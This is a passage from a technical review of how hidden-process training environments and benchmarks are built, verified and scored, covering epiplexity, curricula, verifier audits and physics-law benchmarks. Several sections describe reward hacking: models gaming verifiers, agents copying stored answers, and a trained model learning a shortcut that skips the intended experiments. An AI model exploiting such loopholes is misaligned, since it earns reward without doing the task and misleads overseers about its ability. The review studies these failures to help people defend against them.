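The second experiment of this kind had a solution that required less computation. A Markov chain chooses each symbol at random, with probabilities that depend only on the symbol before it. Finzi and colleagues used eight symbols, so the table of probabilities had eight rows. They drew a new table for each sequence, hid h of its rows, and trained a network to predict the 512 symbols that followed. The network could read the probabilities from the visible rows, but for a hidden row it had to estimate them by counting what had followed that row's symbol earlier in the sequence. For example, if A had followed C seven times out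 of ten, A was a good guess after the next C.

The network learned to read the table first and to count later, which the generator never does because it has the table. Whenever some rows were visible and others hidden, the network's final loss matched the theoretical minimum for using both strategies. Epiplexity was also higher in these mixed cases than when the network saw every row or none, since only the mixed cases required both strategies.

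A network can therefore learn more from a process than the process's code contains. Finzi and colleagues conjecture that there is no general limit on how much more. They prove a much weaker claim, that if one-way functions exist, some data has epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of its length.

These two experiments resemble hidden-process environments more closely than the first does, because the hidden part changes from one example to the next. The network has to infer it from the evidence in each example rather than store it in its weights during training.

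### Does the structure transfer?

The same data can also teach different things depending on the order in which a network sees it. Networks reached the lowest possible loss when they predicted the result of eight steps of rule 30 from the starting row, but not when they predicted the starting row from the result. Finzi and colleagues then looked for a similar effect in chess, where they could also test transfer. They wrote each game from the website Lichess with either the moves or the final board first. A network can work out the board from the moves by simply applying each move in turn, but to predict the moves from the board it has to guess how the players got there.

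With enough compute, the board-first order gave a higher loss and a higher epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues then fine-tuned 10-million-parameter models on two new tasks, using 50,000 examples for each. The board-first model was clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much, but the two models were about equal on chess puzzles.

The formats may explain part of this. The judging task starts with a board, as the board-first games do, while the moves-first model was trained on games that showed the board only at the end. The puzzles start with moves, which suits the moves-first model, and the board-first model had no advantage on them. Finzi and colleagues also stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, not whether that structure is relevant to another task.

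They found the same pattern across broader kinds of data. Web text had more epiplexity than chess games, which had more than small images. Over 99% of the information in the images was random. They suggest this helps explain why training on text transfers so widely.

*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up with some of the same researchers. It describes the link between epiplexity and transfer as "largely untested". Su and colleagues trained a separate 124-million-parameter model on each of five text collections, including Wikipedia and computer code. The correlation between a collection's epiplexity and the model's average score on seven other tasks was 0.88, but with only five points, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to nearly perfect.

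Su and colleagues also used predicted gains in epiplexity to choose training text for a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The model averaged 43.3% on ten tasks, compared with 42.2% with ordinary sampling and 42.8% with the best existing selection method. Finzi and colleagues had already found that this existing method raises epiplexity, although it was not designed to.

The evidence for generated data is weaker. Su and colleagues rewarded a text generator for raising the epiplexity of a learner's training data, and the learner's average score on a set of language tasks rose from 73.9 to 76.7. But text from a generator they had not trained raised it to 76.0. Their results with other rewards may be more useful to a designer. A generator rewarded for predictable text became highly repetitive, and one rewarded only for its effect on the latest batch drifted towards noise. *Self-Play Only Evolves When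 Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) calls the range between these failures a "Goldilocks Zone", whose position depends on the learner.

### When the only feedback is a reward

In all these experiments, the network received the right answer for every token. A model that receives only a reward can miss structure that a supervised learner would pick up. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) built a task called chain-of-parities on which both supervised and reward-only training fail.

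The model receives L random bits, x₁ to x_L, and writes two bits for each of them, yᵢ and zᵢ. It can choose yᵢ freely, but zᵢ must equal zᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ + xᵢ, keeping only the remainder after division by 2 and starting from z₀ = 0. If the input is 101 and the model chooses 0, 1 and 1 for its y bits, the z bits have to be 1, 0 and 0:

- z₁ = 0 + 0 + 1 = 1
- z₂ = 1 + 1 + 0 = 0
- z₃ = 0 + 1 + 1 = 0

A model that hasn't learned the rule gets each z right half the time, so it gets a whole chain of L bits right with probability 2^−L. For 16 bits, that is one attempt in 65,536. With 16 rollouts per task, only about one group in 4,096 would contain a correct chain. Supervised training on a few solved examples doesn't help much either, because the network has to learn which three of the earlier bits determine each z.

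Revealing part of a solution restores the signal. If the model sees everything up to z₁₅, it only has to write the last two bits, and about half of its guesses will be right. Once it has mastered that step, training can withhold the step before it as well, and so on back to the beginning. Each new step then takes about two attempts per success, compared with 65,536 for guessing the whole chain at once.

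Amani and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.2 1B, using 16-bit inputs and 1,024 training examples. For each example, they adjusted how much they revealed based on the model's recent rewards. The model learned the full task in under 700 iterations. Ordinary reinforcement learning after supervised training stayed at a reward of 0.1, which the model received for correct formatting alone. The method made no difference where ordinary reinforcement learning already succeeded, as with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the MATH competition problems.

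A generator could supply such hints without human-written solutions, because it can record every step of the process it runs. But these hints help a model carry out one fixed rule. If every task hides a different program, the equivalent hint would be part of the program, such as its first instruction.

### Why simple instances matter

Easier instances can serve the same purpose as hints. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove that in one simple setting, whether training works at all depends on these easier instances. The model receives the links of two separate chains of n points, in any order, along with a starting point, and must give the last point of the chain containing that starting point. It can write intermediate points before it answers, but only the answer earns a reward. At the start of training, the model slightly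 favours stepping forwards along a chain, though it sometimes steps backwards or jumps to the other chain.

If a fixed share of the training instances start within a few steps of the end, the model learns to step forwards almost every time, on instances of any difficulty, in a training time that grows with n². The proof also assumes that the other instances are fairly hard, but the experiments worked without this condition. If instead every instance starts at least a fixed fraction of n from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes even after a training time exponential in n.

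The reason is that the answer to a long instance carries almost no information about the individual steps. Suppose one step in ten is a random jump. A model that starts three steps from the end has a 73% chance of reaching it without a jump, but a model that starts fifty steps away has only about a 0.5% chance. After a jump, the model is equally likely to finish on either chain. On long instances, stepping forwards slightly more often therefore makes almost no difference to the model's success rate.

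About half of the model's answers here are correct, unlike in chain-of-parities, so a pass-rate filter would keep the long instances even though they are hopeless.

The proof covers only a simplified one-layer transformer, but Ran-Milo and colleagues found the same effect in an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They gave it systems of equations in which variables depend on one another, and rewarded only the final answer and its format. When all the training problems had a complexity of 15, the model solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. An even mix of complexities from 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2%. A mix from 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, although it included no problems as hard as those in the test.

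Simple problems still helped substantially when Ran-Milo and colleagues held constant the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest problems and the training budget, so greater variety doesn't explain the difference. Training only on very simple problems also failed.

### What the model could already do

Both methods depend on the model already being able to do part of the task. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled this starting point by teaching a model particular strategies before reinforcement learning began. Their tasks use arithmetic modulo 11, with symbols in place of numbers and a new key in every prompt so that the model cannot rely on familiar sums.

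In an evaluation problem, the model gets a starting number and a list of operations, and has to find the result modulo 11. For example, starting from 7, adding 3, adding 10 and multiplying by 4 gives 3. In an inversion problem, the model gets the operations and the result, and has to find the starting number. It can undo the multiplication by 4 by multiplying by 3, because 4 × 3 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11. Subtracting 10 and then 3 leads back to 7.

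Krishnamurthy and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on worked solutions with two to five operations. One version of the model saw only forward solutions, which apply the operations in order and, for inversion problems, build up an equation to solve. Another saw only backward solutions, which undo the operations from last to first. A third saw a random mixture. Each then went through reinforcement learning on either short or longer problems. The table gives the percentage of problems with six to nine operations that each version solved:

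| Solutions taught | Test problems | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 2–5 operations | After training on 6–9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | evaluation | 97.1 | 91.7 | 99.3 |
| Forward | inversion | 10.7 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Backward | evaluation | 11.9 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| Backward | inversion | 38.9 | 25.6 | 96.0 |
| Both | evaluation | 64.3 | 91.5 | 97.1 |
| Both | inversion | 27.1 | 32.2 | 94.1 |

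Random guessing among 11 numbers would score about 9%. The forward model stayed near that level on inversion, and the backward model stayed near it on evaluation, so neither learned the strategy it lacked. Inversion was inherently no harder than evaluation, since each operation is as easy to undo as to apply. The model that had both strategies learned within about 40 training steps which one to use for each kind of problem, and then became better at carrying them out.

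Training on short problems did not help the models with one strategy. This need not conflict with Ran-Milo and colleagues' results, because these models had already mastered short problems of the kind that suited them. The backward model also solved 39% of the longer inversion problems before reinforcement learning, so it had many more successes to learn from than Ran-Milo and colleagues' model had on their hard problems. Whether an instance is too hard or too simple depends on the model.

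Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tried problems that chain several evaluations and inversions. Reinforcement learning taught the model to solve longer chains if it had already seen two-part examples, but not if it had seen only the separate parts. Yuan and colleagues had reported in 2025 that models can learn to combine separate skills, and nobody has yet established why the results differ.

### From small networks to large models

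Epiplexity is calculated from supervised losses, so it may be a poor guide to what a model can learn through reinforcement learning. A network that predicts a row of 64 cells gets feedback on every cell, while a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per rollout. Neither Finzi and colleagues nor Su and colleagues tested whether environments with higher epiplexity produce larger gains from reinforcement learning. The finite-field results suggest that the relation could be weak, because the model that knew both strategies improved greatly by learning a one-sentence rule for when to use each.

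The amount of structure also depends on how the learner works. Finzi and colleagues trained some networks to predict 64 steps of rule 54 directly and others to write out every fourth row on the way. Above a certain amount of compute, writing out the rows worked better, and measured epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because the network had learned to just run the rule. A large language model can also write out intermediate steps, or run code, so it may have little to learn from data that a small network could learn a lot from.

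Starting from a pretrained model can also change results. Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers*, trained the small language model GPT-2 on arbitrary pairs of strings, with five inputs leading to each output. From random weights, the loss exceeded the unavoidable minimum by 0.91 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) in the forward direction and 2.07 in the inverse direction. From pretrained weights, the figures were 1.41 and 1.47, so the gap between directions almost disappeared. The task tests memorisation, not rule inference, but the result is a reason not to assume that a difficulty found in a network trained from scratch will persist in a pretrained one.

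The reinforcement learning experiments used pretrained language models, but mostly ones with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained theirs for only 500 to 1,000 steps on 1,024 prompts, which may be too little for a new strategy to appear. They say that new abilities do seem to emerge with longer training on difficult problems.

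## How environments are built and checked

Researchers chose the processes in those experiments individually and studied each one closely, but a training environment samples thousands that nobody will look at. Its designer therefore has to make sure in advance that the evidence determines the answer, that the verifier scores answers fairly, and that a solver can't earn the reward without doing the inference.

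*Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) describes a suite of environments that Openhagen develops and licenses to research and industry partners. In one of them, the solver has to find the faulty resistor in a network. The small circuit below is a much simpler version, but it is enough to show the steps.

### A board with one fault

Four resistors of 100 ohms each, R1 to R4, sit in a row between a 12-volt supply and ground. One of them has failed open (no current gets through), shorted (it acts like plain wire) or drifted to 200 ohms. That makes 12 possible hidden processes, and the generator picks one at random. The solver knows the layout and the kinds of fault. It may measure the voltage at A, B and C, the three joints between neighbouring resistors, then must name the faulty resistor and the fault.

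The generator needs only Ohm's law to work out the readings. If R1 has drifted, for example, the total resistance is 500 ohms and the current is 24 milliamps, so the voltage falls by 4.8 volts across R1 and by 2.4 across each of the others. These are the readings at A, B and C, in volts, for every possible fault:

| Faulty resistor | Open | Shorted | Drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0, 0, 0 | 12, 8, 4 | 7.2, 4.8, 2.4 |
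| R2 | 12, 0, 0 | 8, 8, 4 | 9.6, 4.8, 2.4 |
| R3 | 12, 12, 0 | 8, 4, 4 | 9.6, 7.2, 2.4 |
| R4 | 12, 12, 12 | 8, 4, 0 | 9.6, 7.2, 4.8 |

No two faults give the same three readings, so the fault is identifiable if the solver may measure all three joints.

### Can the evidence settle the answer?

If joint A is sealed, each fault in R1 gives the same readings at B and C as the same fault in R2. Even a perfect solver has to guess between the two, so over all 12 faults it will be right 75% of the time, however often it measures. The designer can unseal the joint, accept either resistor as correct in those cases, or stop generating those faults.

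With 12 candidates, the designer can compare every pair. Larger families need a general argument. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) hides functions that rewrite strings, such as "change an a to b if the letter before it is b". For functions whose output depends on a window of k input letters, the results for every string of up to k letters are provably enough to determine the whole function. With a two-letter alphabet and k = 3, there are 14 such strings, and Hua and colleagues count 256 candidate functions. Raising k to 4 roughly doubles the number of strings needed, to 30, but squares the number of candidates, to 65,536.

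Physical constants can take any value, so nobody can list the candidates. Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026), in *LLM-IDEA*, use a standard engineering test. They calculate how much each predicted reading changes when each constant changes slightly. If some combination of small changes leaves every reading as it was, the observations cannot normally pin down the constants separately. One of their examples is a circuit with a capacitor, in which a quantity x changes at the rate

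(c₀ − x/c₁) / c₂.

Doubling c₀ and c₂ while halving c₁ leaves this rate the same for every x, so no choice of starting point or observation time can separate the three constants. Of the 62 systems tested from the ODEBench benchmark, this was the only one that no permitted experiment could make identifiable. Sixty were identifiable from the first data set, and the remaining one needed one more run from a different starting point.

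The check can also miss problems. Shetty and Braga-Neto's first version wrongly passed the capacitor circuit because rounding errors hid the problem. The check is local, so it can miss a second, very different set of constants that fits equally well.

Whether a process is identifiable depends as much on the experiments as on the process. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an object circling a fixed centre. An attraction that weakens with the square of the distance can produce exactly the same orbit as one that grows in proportion to distance, so even an endless, noise-free recording of the orbit would not show which force is acting. Releasing the object from rest at twice the distance would, because the second force is then eight times as strong as the first.

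Noise makes inference harder even when the right experiment is available. In Yuan and Liu's set-up, the two predicted positions shortly after release differ by 0.138 units, and the sensor has a typical error of 0.1. A solver that picks the prediction closer to the reading after one release will be wrong about 25% of the time, so nobody can reliably solve a task that allows only one release. Averaging the readings from ten releases reduces the error rate to about 1.5%.

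### How much may the solver measure?

A solver allowed three readings on the resistor board can measure everything, so the task tests only the analysis. With two readings, the choice of joint matters. A reading at B always leaves exactly two candidates, and a second reading at A or C separates them. A solver that always measures the same two joints, regardless of the first result, can tell only nine cases apart and is right 75% of the time.

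Choosing each reading after seeing the previous ones helps more on larger boards. A row of 16 resistors has 48 possible faults. A solver that starts in the middle and keeps halving the stretch that contains the fault can find it in four readings. If it has to choose all four joints in advance, it can distinguish at most 15 cases, for a success rate of about 31%.

Lorup measured the same thing across the suite with an oracle, a scripted reference solver that tracks every hypothesis consistent with the evidence. The oracle analysed the results of every permitted experiment, run in a fixed sequence. In a family where the task is to tell reaction mechanisms apart, the oracle solved 98–100% of the standard instances, so the difficulty lies entirely in the analysis. In a family where the task is to find a rule about triples of numbers, it solved 2–28%, and only this kind of family trains a model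 to choose experiments.

### Scoring without demanding the designer's words

If an answer can be written in only one way, as with "R3, open", a verifier can compare it with the stored answer. A rule can be written in several ways. Suppose the hidden rule concerns triples of digits from 0 to 9, and the designer wrote it as "the second number minus the first equals the third minus the second". A solver who answers that the middle number is the average of the other two is correct, but a verifier that checks for the designer's wording will reject the answer. Testing both rules on all 1,000 triples shows that they are equivalent, because they accept the same 50.

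| Answer | Triples it accepts | Disagreements with the hidden rule |
|---|---|---|
| The middle number is the average of the others | 50 | 0 |
| The numbers rise in equal steps | 20 | 30 |
| No triple fits | 0 | 50 |

The second answer is worded most like the designer's sentence, but it leaves out falling triples such as 7, 5, 3 and constant ones such as 4, 4, 4. A solver that tested only rising triples could easily arrive at it. Partial credit also needs care. If the score is the share of triples on which an answer agrees with the hidden rule, the second answer would get 97% and the useless third one 95%. Giving the accepted triples as a group the same weight as the rejected ones lowers these scores to 70% and 50%.

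Lorup's verifier for such rules checks all 1,000 triples and gives credit only for complete agreement. It also compares a program repair with the intended program on every permitted input, and it compares a guessed automaton with the hidden one by behaviour. Comparing the automata's state tables would be unfair because, as *Probabilistic Bisimulation for Parameterized Anonymity and Uniformity Verification* (2025) explains, the smallest automaton for a language is unique only up to the names of its states.

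Equivalence is easy to misjudge by eye. Hua and colleagues give two descriptions of what they call the same function. One changes an a to b after the letter b, and the other changes it after ab or bb. Running both would have exposed the difference. On the string "ba", the first gives "bb", but the second changes nothing because no letter comes before the b.

No program can list every case of a rule about an everyday category, so *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether the guessed category is identical to the hidden one, narrower, broader, overlapping or separate. If the hidden rule is "animal", the guess "mammal" counts as narrower. This method compares meanings, but it again relies on a judge that can make mistakes.

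When there are too many inputs to test, the verifier can score predictions on a sample of unseen ones, as long as plausible wrong answers fail on some of them. Random strings would not work for an automaton that accepts only one string, because a solver that predicts rejection every time would probably pass. If the verifier tests a rule only on the examples the solver was given, a list of those examples can pass as a rule. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues found in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) that repeating the test with the objects renamed closes this loophole.

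Some tasks require a decision instead of a description. The verifier can then measure how well the decision works and compare it with the best possible result. On the resistor board, it could divide the smallest number of readings that guarantees the answer (two) by the number the solver took, so a correct diagnosis after three readings would score 2/3. This requires the designer to know the optimum, which may be hard to compute. Lorup avoids this problem by publishing a specification, such as how a controller must perform, and simulating the submitted design on the hidden system to check whether the design meets the specification.

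If a task may have several valid solutions, the verifier should accept any of them, not just the stored one. For Sudoku, Zeng and colleagues check only whether the answer follows the puzzle's rules.

### How often verifiers are wrong

Errors of this kind are common in published benchmarks. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit in which running test answers confirmed defects in several official verifiers:

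- In Agents' Last Exam, 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one.
- In DeepSWE, 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to a known correct repair with one part removed.
- In MCP-Atlas, which uses a language model as the judge, 47 of 500 tasks rejected a correct paraphrase, and 72 got different verdicts on identical input.

Most of these tasks have no hidden generating process. Storing such a process makes a sound verifier easier to write, but doesn't help the verifier find the answer in a response. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) recommends testing a verifier on deliberately wrong and oddly formatted answers before training starts. An arithmetic verifier designed to be careless, which took the first number anywhere in a response, accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 28, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed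 the rest.

Ray also warns that a verifier can become too strict. Ray's own test of two existing mathematics checkers gives little evidence of this, since the stricter one accepted all 40 correct answers and rejected ten wrong answers that the other had accepted. *VerifierBench* (2026) gives stronger evidence. In some of the cases it examined, verifiers written by AI agents imposed requirements that the task did not contain. The agents missed this because they tested only solutions that happened to meet those requirements, or never confirmed that any valid solution passed.

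### A distinction no experiment could make

The physics benchmark *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) contained a subtler form of the same mistake. An agent investigates simulated worlds by placing particles and watching them move. It then submits a written explanation, which a language model grades against a human-written rubric, and a program that predicts new trajectories. The agent passes only if both are good enough.

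Shetty and Braga-Neto checked whether the permitted experiments could settle every claim that the rubrics reward. In two of the 11 public worlds they could not. Full marks there require the agent to attribute the force to a "fractional operator" and not to an ordinary power law. But at distance r the simulated force is exactly proportional to

1 / r^(3 − 2α),

where α is the operator's setting. That is a power law. For every α, an ordinary power law with the exponent 3 − 2α predicts identical motion in every experiment the agent could run.

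One of the two rubrics also contradicts its own simulation. The rubric describes a force that falls off more slowly than 1/r, the usual law in two dimensions. The simulation runs at α = 0.5, where the force is 1/r² and falls off faster.

Shetty and Braga-Neto then compared the published results, averaged for each model in each world. Among results with accurate trajectories, all 15 in the two faulty worlds had failing explanations, as did 5 of 9 in the worlds where the standard experiment could settle every claim (p = 0.012). This fits their diagnosis, but 11 of the 15 failures come from the world whose rubric also has the physics backwards, so the comparison cannot show which fault caused them. The equivalence follows from algebra and doesn't depend on the comparison.

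A designer might reply that one explanation is simpler or deeper than the other. For abstract puzzles, *A2RBench* (2026) similarly notes that several rules can fit any set of examples and looks for the simplest, most general one. This standard is fair if the task states it and specifies how simplicity is measured. In the fractional world, most physicists would probably call the power law simpler.

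### Setting the difficulty

Zeng and colleagues give each environment a numbered difficulty setting, such as the length of a list to sort, so that the problems get harder as the model improves. The setting starts at zero. When the model gets at least 90% of its attempts right at the hardest current level, the environment adds the next level and eventually drops the easiest. They design the levels so that a model that can solve a harder one can also solve the easier ones.

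Fixed difficulty ranges worked less well. A model trained on levels 0 and 1 of a single environment mastered both and stopped learning. With levels 0 to 100, most problems were too hard to be useful. After 400 steps of training on 256 environments together, the highest level reached varied from 0 to 12 across environments, so no single range would have suited them all.

Raising the difficulty can also break an environment that was sound. On the four-resistor board, the closest two readings at the middle joint are 0.8 volts apart. On a row of 16, a short in the lower half gives 5.60 volts at the middle joint, and a drifted resistor in the upper half gives 5.65. A voltmeter with an error of 0.1 volts can distinguish the readings on the small board, but it can't separate these two cases on the large one in a single reading. The designer therefore has to repeat the identifiability check at every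 difficulty level.

### Screening for shortcuts

A shortcut policy is a strategy that earns reward without the intended inference. On the small board, always answering "R1, open" succeeds one time in 12. If a biased generator made half of all faults an open R1, the same answer would succeed half the time. Measuring B once and then guessing also succeeds half the time, even with an unbiased generator. On the row of 16, taking one reading and then guessing succeeds only one time in eight.

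Lorup turned this kind of check into a formal gate. Each level of difficulty in *Openhagen Worlds* has to pass a test with scripted solvers on 64 instances:

| Scripted solver | What it does | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | tracks every hypothesis and picks the most informative experiment | at least 75% solved |
| Naive policy | follows the strongest plausible strategy without deduction, such as probing in a fixed order | at most 25% solved |
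| Each gated shortcut | follows one specific habit, such as repeating the answer to another instance | at most 35% solved |

Meeting the oracle's requirement shows that the task can be solved from what the solver can see. Meeting the other two shows that the reward depends on more than habit. The suite contains 27 families with 178 levels, and all of them passed. Fifteen families are puzzles and idealised laboratory problems, such as finding counterfeit coins, causes or program bugs. Two test long calculations and auditing evidence, and the other ten simulate physics and chemistry. Every task states its complete scoring rule, and filters reject instances that the permitted experiments cannot settle. Seeds and stored answers must also stay out of the agent's reach, because an agent that can read or regenerate them can earn the reward by copying.

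With 64 instances, a level near a limit can pass by luck. When Lorup repeated the check on fresh instances, the naive policy solved 17 of 64 at one physics level, one more than the gate allows. More fundamentally, the gate catches only shortcuts that somebody has thought to script.

### What stayed hard for stronger models

Of the 178 levels, 86 belong to a harder "frontier" tier for the fifteen puzzle and laboratory families. Some of these levels consist of a single, more difficult question. Others are campaigns of three, five or at least eight linked questions about one hidden system, and the agent has to answer all of them correctly. In the longest campaigns, older results disappear from view, and the agent has to use a notebook to record what it will need.

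Lorup tested models on 84 withheld instances, one for each of 14 families at each of six frontier levels:

| Solver | Single questions (of 42) | Campaigns (of 42) | Total (of 84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, default effort, up to 16,384 tokens per call | 19 | 13 | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, maximum effort, up to 393,216 tokens per call | 29 | 28 | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 | 34 | 71 |
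| Oracle | 38 | 41 | 79 |

Much of the apparent difficulty for Flash therefore came from having too little room to reason. Across the frontier tier, it had hit the smaller token limit on 27% of its decisions. Lorup changed the effort setting and the limit together, so the result doesn't separate their effects. Still, a designer who measures difficulty under a tight token limit may mistake an interrupted calculation for a failure of inference. Lorup also tuned the frontier tier to be hard for Flash under the tight limit, which puts Flash at a disadvantage in comparisons with other models.

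GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, came close to the oracle everywhere except in the longest campaigns, where it solved 8 of 14 and the oracle 13. Lorup then built still harder candidates, all of which passed the gate, and tried them on Sol:

| What made the task harder | Solved by Sol | Solved by the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden law with extra structure, seen through a drifting instrument | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
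| Group testing in which one or two results are false | 29 of 32 | 31 of 32 |
| Counterfeit-coin campaigns with 13 or 20 batches | 3 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| A campaign of 16 linked laws | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Adding hidden structure did little to make the tasks harder for Sol, because it could use a Python tool to run the same exhaustive search as the oracle, and it designed error-correcting tests without the tool. Longer campaigns usually worked. Of 21 further campaigns in other families or with harder settings, 13 kept Sol's success rate at or below Lorup's target of 40%. Sol still solved 15 of 16 long campaigns about electrical networks. It solved only 4 of 16 instances of the hardest version of the number-triple task, an existing type of single question. Each level had only eight or sixteen instances, so these results show the direction of the effect more reliably than the exact success rates.

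The failures suggest that the long campaigns are hard partly because the environment hides old results, so Sol has to rely on its notes. In the 32 failed campaigns that Lorup audited, Sol had used up its experiments every time, and in 29 of them it had written fewer notes than the notebook could hold. It often used experiments to rediscover facts it had lost. Keeping good records is part of science, but it is a different skill from inferring a hidden process.

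### Training a small model on the suite

Lorup also trained a model with 9 billion parameters on the easier tier using expert iteration, in which a model attempts many tasks and trains on its successful attempts, over several rounds. Later rounds also included some successful attempts by two larger models. On new instances from the twelve puzzle and laboratory families used in training, the success rate rose from 9.0% to 14.8%. On three families not used in training, it rose from 8.3% to 16.7%, but all of that gain came from two of the three, too few to show that the improvement would extend to other families.

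Part of the improvement came from better formatting. The gain was largest in group testing, where the untrained model had ended 59% of its attempts without a valid action. The gain on the other eleven trained families was 3.4 percentage points. The five families in which the model had never succeeded before training gained at most one solved instance each. Training had little or nothing to reinforce at those levels, as with GRPO groups in which every attempt fails.

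In a family about causes and effects, training also strengthened a shortcut that the gate had let through. Some questions in this family ask for the joint effect of two variables and should be answered by intervening on them. During training, the share of these answers that the model based on the initial observations alone rose from 5 of 23 to 19 of 24. Such estimates are close enough to be accepted on only 7–16% of instances, well below the gate's 35% limit. But the model's own success rate on these questions was hardly better, so intervening brought little extra reward. The same limit is therefore looser for a weak solver than for a strong one. Lorup recommends also checking which experiments the model ran in an attempt before using that attempt for training.

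A second study used reinforcement learning to train an agent on laboratory tasks outside the 27 families. The agent receives a claim about a treatment, a data table and a budget. It analyses the data, designs and runs a replication, and then keeps, revises or rejects the claim, or calls the evidence insufficient. The verifier recomputes each analysis that the agent cites. Training used 384 tasks with eight attempts at each, and took 9.4 hours on one graphics processor. On 30 new tasks of the same kind, the success rate rose from 22.1% to 72.1%.

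The gain was large but did not extend to a related task, deciding whether two measuring methods are interchangeable, where success went from 14.1% to 12.5%. When Lorup replaced a third of the training tasks with tasks of this kind, success on them reached 32.8%, but success on replication reached only 58.3%. On a broader set of laboratory problems, the model trained on replication alone improved from 50.1% to 60.5%, mainly because it finished more answers in the required format. On the items that both versions finished, accuracy barely changed, from 64.5% before training to 64.2% after. Each result comes from a single training run.

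The two studies don't show that reinforcement learning is better than expert iteration, because they used different tasks and slightly different starting models. The laboratory model also began with a much higher success rate, so it had far more successes to learn from.

### Where the work goes

Most of the work goes into making sure that the reward for diagnosing a faulty circuit board measures inference, since generating the board takes only a random number and Ohm's law. For each family, Lorup needed a generator, a verifier, an oracle and a set of scripted cheats. Passing 178 levels through the gate took more than 34,000 scripted attempts, even counting only one shortcut per level. The computer time is modest, but few people understand a family well enough to write its ideal solver and imagine how a model might avoid the problem.

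Zeng and colleagues tried using language models to build environments in 2025, but went back to building them by hand because the models struggled to write unambiguous tasks, reliable generators and robust verifiers. Models have improved a great deal since then, but automated checking still matters. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that 12.4% of the tasks that an internal check had marked as feasible in generated websites were impossible. Its system for verifying and repairing the environments reduced this to 2.3%.

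The checks hold only for the set-up the designer tested. A longer row of resistors, a noisier voltmeter or a sealed joint changes what the solver can find out, so the designer has to run the checks again.

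## Benchmarks: how well current models recover hidden laws and programs

A benchmark can use the same kind of hidden process and verifier as a training environment, but its score is used to evaluate the model rather than train it. In the benchmarks described here, the model has to run its own experiments to infer the hidden process.

### Altered laws of physics

A model that has read physics textbooks can write down Newton's law of gravitation without running an experiment. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses altered laws. It changes exponents or operators in 12 known laws, so that a force might fall off with the cube of the distance instead of the square. This gives 108 laws, each in three settings, for a total of 324 tasks. *SciGame* (2026) also sets some of its games in a counterfactual world.

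In the simplest setting, the model chooses the inputs, such as two masses and a distance, and the environment returns the resulting force. In the other two settings, the law is part of a larger system, and the output might show only how an object moves. The prompt supplies the system's other equations, which the model has to use to infer the hidden law from the output.

The model submits its law as a Python function. The main score, symbolic accuracy, counts an answer as correct if it has the right mathematical form, regardless of its constants. A language model judges the form, and it agreed with human experts 98.3% of the time. A second score measures prediction error.

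Zheng and colleagues tested 11 models in 2025. The eight that reason at length before answering solved 74–97% of the easiest tasks. On the hardest, only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 6%. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, published newer results in November 2026, but only for smaller models. They ran each model in ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting, and also in EpiCompass, their own scaffold. (A scaffold, or harness, is the program around a model that manages its prompts, memory and tools.) EpiCompass records which observations support or contradict each hypothesis, and has the model compare four candidates whenever it proposes a new one. The table gives symbolic accuracy in percent:

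| Model and set-up | Easy law on its own | Hard law in a complex system | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 16.7 | 0.7 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 93.1 | 5.6 | 50.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 96.5 | 16.7 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 90.3 | 40.3 | 75.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, ReAct (2026) | 78.7 | 7.4 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, EpiCompass (2026) | 90.7 | 17.6 | 53.0 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B, ReAct (2026) | 94.4 | 12.5 | 66.5 |
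| Muse-Glimmer-30B, EpiCompass (2026) | 94.4 | 16.7 | 72.1 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash scored lower in ReAct than its predecessor did in 2025, which suggests that the two set-ups are not directly comparable. These figures don't measure how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

Random noise in the data at a level of only 0.0001 cut GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12–16%. More noise reduced accuracy further, although the prediction error stayed fairly stable. A model can therefore fit the data about as well as before while getting the form of the law wrong.

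Access to Python helped weak models and slightly harmed most of the stronger ones. GPT-4.1 rose from 5.8% to 18.9%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 50.6% to 40.9%. Zheng and colleagues suspect that strong models used Python to refine the first plausible equation instead of looking for a better one, though they describe their evidence as correlational.

### Knowing what the variables mean

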